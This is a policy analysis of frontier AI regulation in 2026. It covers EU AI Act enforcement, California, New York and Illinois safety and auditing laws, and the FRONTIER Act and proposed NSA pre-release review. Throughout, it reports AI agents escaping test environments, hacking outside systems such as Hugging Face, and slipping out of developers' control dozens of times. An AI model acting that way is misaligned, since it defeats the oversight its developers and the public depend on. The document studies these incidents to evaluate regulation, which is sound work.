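All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and hacking, and test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models as having it.

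The statute doesn't define a good test or an acceptable risk. Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the Code or by other means. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

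A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company makes that decision first, and it can release the model without waiting for a reply or getting approval from a notified body or other certifier. The AI Office can object afterwards.

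The Code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to doing its own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in judging the risk. The shortage of competent evaluators could make this second exception important. The developer also chooses the evaluators, so the Code doesn't remove the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found among Gujarat's auditors.

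The Code took about a year to write, and the Commission can accept a new version more easily than Parliament can amend the Act. The amending law simplified the process further by removing the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone. The Commission now publishes its view of whether a code is adequate, and companies can rely on a code it finds adequate. Signing still doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, so the AI Office can investigate a signatory like any other company.

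### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

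For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Suppose the developer would gain €400 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model earlier, and that it sees a 1 in 2 chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine is €300 million, so it still gains by skipping the tests. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably a stronger deterrent, because it can take away the sales that made rushing attractive. In Askell and colleagues' terms, this power lowers the advantage of rushing when other developers do not.

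The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending formal requests for information to AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some developers of advanced models had to answer questions about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data had to provide one and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules.

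Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that the AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". A company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but the Act allows the Commission to fine a model provider that doesn't comply with a request or gives misleading answers.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details about the agents that had broken into outside systems over the summer, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies before the end of the year or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine against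 a model developer under the Act.

The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether it covers the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Even if the official is right, the Act would apply only after the containment had failed. The developer would have had no duty under the Act to secure the test beforehand, so the Act would work more like liability than like a safety rule. Bloomberg's sources suggested a stronger argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

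The AI Office also lacks staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy think tank, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office does have a panel of 60 independent experts to help it, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its investigators will need whistleblowers to learn of warnings like those OpenAI missed in May and June, which were known only inside the company.

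Some of the procedure is also unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules from October under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. This would stop companies from escaping a fine by dragging out a case. But a fine imposed ten years after an offence would concern a model that had been out of use for most of that time.

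Politics may also slow enforcement. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and nearly all the leading developers outside China are American. Developers know that the Commission has to weigh the risk of a trade dispute before imposing each large fine.

### Have companies changed what they do?

The Act has clearly changed what companies sign and publish. Most of the leading Western developers accepted the Code's safety chapter, which commits them to a safety framework, outside tests and incident reports. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and many other companies had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. The Act probably made these promises harder to abandon, but it's difficult to show that it did more.

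The requests for training-data summaries better show what the law did before anyone could enforce it. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Some may have had an excuse, because models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, publishing a summary is one of the Act's easier duties, and many companies seem to have waited until the Commission could fine them.

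OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to the Code's rules on external evaluation in July 2025. They agreed to embedded evaluators more than a year later, after the agents' attacks and Amodei's essay. Those evaluators have much more access than the Code requires. The incidents and the public reaction explain the change better than the Act does.

OpenAI already had duties under the Act when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Commission couldn't penalize violations until three weeks later. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how well the Act works with its penalties in force. Requiring faster reporting might not have helped much. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly well within that limit, and the harmful delay came before it learned of its model's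 involvement.

Companies can also respond to European rules by not releasing their models in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its dispute at the time was mostly about privacy law. Withholding a dangerous model makes Europeans somewhat safer, but they remain exposed to agents that escape from a test in California. They also lose a useful product if the withheld model is harmless.

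### Too expensive or too weak?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. EU lawmakers accepted part of this complaint, acknowledging in the amending law's preamble that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected. When a requirement has no standard, companies have to guess what an inspector will accept, and small companies are less able to afford lawyers to advise them.

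Defenders of the Act can reply that most high-risk providers will assess themselves and that the heaviest duties for models fall on companies that spend billions on training. They can also point out that people from industry do much of the work on the standards committees, so the delay isn't only the regulators' fault. I would add that moving the dates favours firms that waited over those that prepared on time, a drawback the companies didn't mention in their letter.

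Critics on the other side think the EU has diluted the Act. Besides the delays, the amending law removes machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules, narrows the definition of a safety component and weakens the duty to train staff who use AI. The Commission could have written its own temporary specifications when the standards were late, but the preamble lists those as delayed too.

The amendments, however, left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged and tightened the law elsewhere. They gave the AI Office power to inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, and to impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that this ban took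 effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. Parliament and the member states added the ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal in early 2026. It came into force less than a year later, partly because a ban on a specific product doesn't need a technical standard to explain it.

The claim that the Act has been weakened is therefore stronger for the rules on high-risk systems than for those on frontier models. A job applicant whom a hiring system unfairly rejects in 2027 will have less protection than the original Act would have provided. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duties as before, and a regulator can now fine them.

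## State laws in California, Illinois and New York

Most of the leading frontier developers are American, and Congress had passed no general law on frontier safety when several states wrote their own. California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. California also sets rules for AI auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois requires a yearly audit.

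| Law | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Nothing from developers; auditors must register and stay independent | In stages, 2027 to 2029 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Major developers have an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

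### Publishing the rules

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must disclose a safety framework, report certain critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. They must also follow their published frameworks and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

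SB 53 mainly reduces information asymmetry. Customers, insurers, investors and rivals can see what a developer has promised, which may make developers a little more confident that their rivals are being careful. But the law does little about harm to outsiders. In the example from the opening section, a safety measure costs a developer $5 million and saves it only $1 million in expected losses. If the developer had promised the measure in its framework and was certain to pay the maximum fine for skipping it, the measure would save it $2 million, which is still less than the cost.

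New York's RAISE Act changes the same incentive. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The original bill would have addressed the externality directly by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if a $3 million fine were certain, it would be $1 million too small to give the developer in the example a reason to act. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and read what they submit.

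### Holding a developer to rules it wrote

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" in hacking ability under its own framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its instructions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which its tests had not shown. The complaint apparently led to no public action under SB 53.

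I doubt a court could easily settle this kind of dispute, because the company that wrote the rule is also the best witness to what it meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A similar principle for safety frameworks would at least give developers a reason to write clearly.

A careful developer can also end up in more legal trouble than a careless one. A developer that promises ten tests and carries out eight has broken the law, while one that promises five and carries out all five has complied. Company lawyers will therefore recommend shorter, vaguer frameworks.

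A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains more ambitious commitments, as voluntary. This is a reasonable way to stay ambitious without inviting lawsuits, but it means the state can enforce only the commitments a developer is willing to make enforceable.

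### Incidents that the law may not count

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. The definition may therefore not cover agents that break into another company's servers but hurt nobody. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified.

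On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), which carries an NPR report, adds that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and discouraging staff from raising safety concerns.

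OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it is cooperating with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A public nuisance is conduct that endangers the community at large, so this claim addresses harm to strangers more directly than a disclosure law does. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. These remedies could matter a great deal, but the civil penalties might be too small to. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, although it might count violations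 in a way that made the total far larger.

Disclosure laws may still help in cases like this one. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive, and the more detail a developer has to publish, the easier it is to compare its promises with its actions.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the auditing of AI companies. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets an auditor apply for the higher status of independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing the state that it has the expertise to assess AI risks. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

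AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. These probably include a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but not a study of how fast its research is going, like the one METR carried out at Anthropic. Mondaq sets out the main rules for auditors.

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
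- It can't evaluate its own earlier work.
- It can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit.
- Its report must give the results and supporting documents, the limits of the audit, fixes for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards.
- It must keep its reports and evidence for at least ten years.

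The state can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. An auditor also can't punish staff for whistleblowing, according to CalMatters. These rules might stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic's compliance with state law because it is Anthropic's business partner, but Anthropic could still choose and pay another auditor.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which also lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses. The fee must be at "reasonable market rates" and can't depend on the result. In Gujarat, however, the market rate was too low for an honest audit, and auditors had reason to please their clients even without a bonus. The ban on paying by results might also rule out a reform like Gujarat's later one, which paid auditors for accuracy.

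The state can suspend or terminate an IVO's status for bias, incompetence, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the state judges whether they are good enough. The law doesn't require the government to set the safety outcome that IVOs must achieve, as it would in Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market.

Together the two laws make audits easier to trust, so they reduce information asymmetry when a developer chooses to be audited. They don't affect the race between developers, and a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to be audited.

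### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 gives developers one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company can show the court that it had an audit under a standard identified through the law. The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court decides how much it matters.

Older descriptions of SB 813 are based on earlier drafts, which offered companies much more. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that under the 2025 bill, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. A court would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, as in Fathom's model legislation. Legislators later dropped this presumption. An intermediate draft, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission to write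 both minimum standards and more demanding ones. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission and its standards too.

To illustrate the effect of the change with invented numbers, suppose a developer faces $200 million of claims a year and would lose 60 per cent of them by value, so it expects to pay $120 million. An audit, including fixing what it finds, costs $20 million.

| Legal effect of the audit | Share of claims lost | Expected damages | Saving | Worth $20 million? |
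|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $60 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Relevant evidence only | 55% | $110 million | $10 million | No |

The presumption would have persuaded this developer to have an audit, but it would also have halved the developer's expected damages. If the auditor was lenient, the public would have given up much of the threat of lawsuits for very little safety. The final wording keeps most of that threat but will probably lead to fewer audits. I think the legislature made the safer choice, because little is known yet about the quality of AI auditors.

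The clause could also discourage developers from getting an audit if they aren't prepared to fix the problems it finds. It doesn't say that an audit helps only the defendant, so a victim could presumably cite a report that found serious deficiencies and ask why the company hadn't corrected them.

### When the California rules start

Newsom shortened the state's deadlines nine days after signing the laws. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the May 2027 deadline refers to the section of state law that contains the criteria for IVOs, and the December 2027 deadline refers to the section on the auditor registry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) interprets the order the same way, but Mondaq gives both dates for the registry.

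| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors from covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gives the original registry date. The order therefore gives auditors 13 months to register before the ban begins. It brings forward the date when a developer, a court or another state could use an approved auditor, but it doesn't change any developer's incentives by itself.

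### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Covered developers can't avoid bad news by declining an audit. Because they all have to pay for one, a careful developer also doesn't fall behind rivals that would otherwise skip it. The law addresses both information asymmetry and competition, though its effect on competition is small because an audit costs far less than a long delay to a model.

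Auditors can be dishonest even when audits are compulsory, as Gujarat's old system showed. Requiring audits can even make developers more tempted to shop for a lenient auditor, since those that dislike strict auditors can no longer go without one. If developers hire their own auditors under SB 315, the reliability of the audits will depend largely on how strictly Illinois enforces the requirement that auditors be independent.

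An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework can catch broken promises, which is more than SB 53 achieves without an auditor. But such an audit would pass a developer that promised little and might fail one that made ambitious promises. Auditing against an outside standard avoids this problem, but someone has to write the standard first. Under either approach, the developer doesn't pay for the harm it might do to strangers unless a regulator or court acts on the auditor's findings.

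One benefit could reach beyond Illinois. If guaranteed demand brings in new auditors, as Hadfield and Clark expect, they could register in California too.

Two other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to Fathom AI (2026), which campaigns for them.

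### California considers going further

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law: auditors based inside frontier developers, independent checks of the documents developers file, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover recent losses of control. The last change suggests that the governor's office also doubted whether SB 53 covered those losses.

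The state's Government Operations Agency met the deadline with its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Gillian Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers, and the proposals look much like her regulatory market. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals, under which the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give the state their unredacted findings.

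These changes would address several weaknesses of the existing laws. A state standard would stop developers from writing the rules they are audited against. The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, who can decide not to work with them again. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident. The wider definition of an incident seems more valuable to me than the shorter deadline, because a developer doesn't have to report an incident that the law doesn't count.

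According to CalMatters, the report proposes funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This could work against the other proposals, because a developer that bought a more thorough audit would also pay more towards CalCompute. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise the money without making thorough audits more expensive.

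The shutdown power would let officials halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey in the meantime. This would address the externality directly, but only when officials knew about the danger. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alarm and let the test continue, and no state inspector was there to object. An order to a developer would also do little about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

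Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. This is the only measure in the report that would directly limit the pace of the race. In Gan's model, audits leave that pace unchanged. California has unusual leverage because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to Newsom's order. But a developer could move the restricted research elsewhere, and the cap would not bind rivals in other states or countries.

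In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut models down, saying it focused on the size of models rather than where people used them. His position has changed a great deal since the agents' attacks. He is widely expected to run for president, and his term ends in January. The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts, and legislators could introduce bills only from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power.

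### The industry's objections and its support

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter dated 25 August. It said that methods for auditing AI were still immature and that California risked adopting rules different from those elsewhere, even though developers work across state and national borders. It wanted the state to rely on international standards, and one committee had already published more than 20 of these for AI.

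This fragmentation has so far been fairly mild for frontier developers. New York's law resembles California's, and a developer can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. SB 813 directs officials to accept audits done for similar purposes where practicable. The burden would grow if states began to require different tests for the same danger, or if an auditor accepted by one state was not independent enough for another. A federal law could also replace the state rules altogether. But waiting for international standards has drawbacks, as Europe found when its standards arrived too late for the AI Act's original timetable.

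The alliance's complaint about quality is stronger. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have outside accreditation, independently validated methods or a minimum amount of experience. If officials set low standards, the state's approval could make a weak auditor look trustworthy. The alliance's preferred alternatives, such as impact assessments, don't solve this problem, because the company being assessed carries them out.

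The alliance also warned that the clause about lawsuits would push companies to buy audits defensively. For the public, that pressure is the main reason to have the clause. But the alliance's lawyers are right that the law doesn't explain who "identifies" a standard or how. A developer is less likely to pay for an audit if it can't tell whether a court will recognise it.

OpenAI belongs to the alliance, yet it supported both bills in a blog post on the day Newsom signed them. It also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Supporting SB 813 carried little risk for OpenAI, because the law doesn't require it to do anything and might help it in court. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, when its rivals were less enthusiastic about the bill. It also welcomed the November report, though only in general terms, as a step forward for the discussion of independent evaluation.

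Executives don't always share their company's public position. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. If the California legislature takes up the proposals for state standards, assigned auditors and emergency shutdowns, developers will have to take a position on rules that could delay their models.

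## The FRONTIER Act and the proposal for government review before release

Congress could replace many of the state laws with a single national one. Two bills from 2026 would put very different people in charge of checking frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would have private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department examine the largest developers year-round. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, examine powerful models before companies released them. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither bill, so federal oversight still depended on a voluntary executive order from June and on the White House accord.

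### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The sponsors' text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts them into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

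| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties (higher tiers also have the duties of lower ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; send the government regular summaries of the risks from models used internally |
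| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

To enter the top tier, a developer has to pass both the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds cited in commentary on the bill. A start-up that had spent $15 billion on a very capable model but had no revenue yet would therefore stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to write a safety framework. A subsidiary of a rich company couldn't avoid the duty this way, because the bill also counts the revenue of affiliates.

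The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, though it may have more need to lower them. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below 10²⁶ operations. Officials would then have to ask Congress for a new law.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning that its agents were responsible. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that an agent that merely reached the internet in May was still under its control. Members of the public could also file reports.

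### Two kinds of check

An auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no government licence.

A developer that violated its framework could be fined up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If the framework promised the $5 million safety measure from the opening section's example and the government was certain to detect a violation, skipping the measure for five days could cost the developer $5 million in fines, so it would do better to keep its promise. As in California, though, a developer could avoid the fines by promising less.

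The continuing assessment of very large developers deals with that problem, because an IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough as well as whether the developer follows it. The IVO would also examine the developer's governance, monitoring and response to the risks it finds, including those from models it never releases, and would report at least every six months.

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The standard counts harm to strangers, so it addresses the externality directly. But it is weaker than the one economists would choose, because a model can pass without safety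 measures that are worth their cost. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion. It would pass without a measure that cost $5 million and reduced the expected loss by $20 million. Estimates of the benefits would also come mainly from the developer, which has an incentive to be optimistic.

An IVO would recommend corrections but couldn't block a release or fine anyone. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considered that response adequate. The bill contains no direct penalty for rejecting the recommendations, but it lets the Commerce Department write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, and the strength of the scheme could depend on those rules.

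### Licensing the assessors

To get a licence, an applicant would submit its planned tests and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on particular dangers, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed for biological weapons.

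The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, lost its independence or relied on methods that had become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had reported the problem and proposed an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems in writing. It may also lead cautious IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, making it hard for officials to pick out the serious ones.

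Each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it, which is the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. To guard against this, the bill requires the IVO to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to regulations due within 180 days of enactment. Those regulations must at least require IVOs to disclose their funding sources.

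The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. Negligence wouldn't be enough, although it was enough for women with PIP implants to win a case against TÜV Rheinland. The shield would probably attract more assessors, since a small non-profit risks ruin if it can be sued for billions. Such a non-profit couldn't pay those damages anyway, so the threat of a catastrophic lawsuit would deter carelessness less than it appears to. But without that threat, an IVO's main reason to be careful would be to keep its licence.

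Congress would also get a yearly report from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out of the market and how independent they are.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, to new models trained largely on its outputs. Violating the order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who violated it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

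This power may be broader than the word "imminent" implies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a model that creates such a chance today, even if the disaster would be years away. A court might well read it more narrowly.

No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary chose to do nothing, no other agency could step in on that ground.

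### What would happen to the state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act would use it to stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State attorneys general could still receive developers' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

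Some state powers would probably survive. The bill protects laws that apply to businesses generally, such as the nuisance and unfair competition laws that California has used to sue OpenAI. California's two laws on auditors might also survive, because they impose duties on auditors, not developers. But the state's November proposal to require independent testing would be at serious risk of being blocked.

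The bill came out of a longer draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which would have pre-empted state laws on model development. That pre-emption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. If the federal rules proved weak, the states would have to wait for Congress to change them.

### Review by the National Security Agency

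Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to any covered model, new or substantially modified, before releasing it. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

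The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June sets up a much milder framework, under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it more widely. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and the final order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. ML Strategies notes that classified thresholds for hacking ability determine which models the order covers, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular model should have gone through the process.

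The order built on existing practice. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported in May that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already reviewing some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to screen the largest developers' models and refuse contracts to companies whose models failed.

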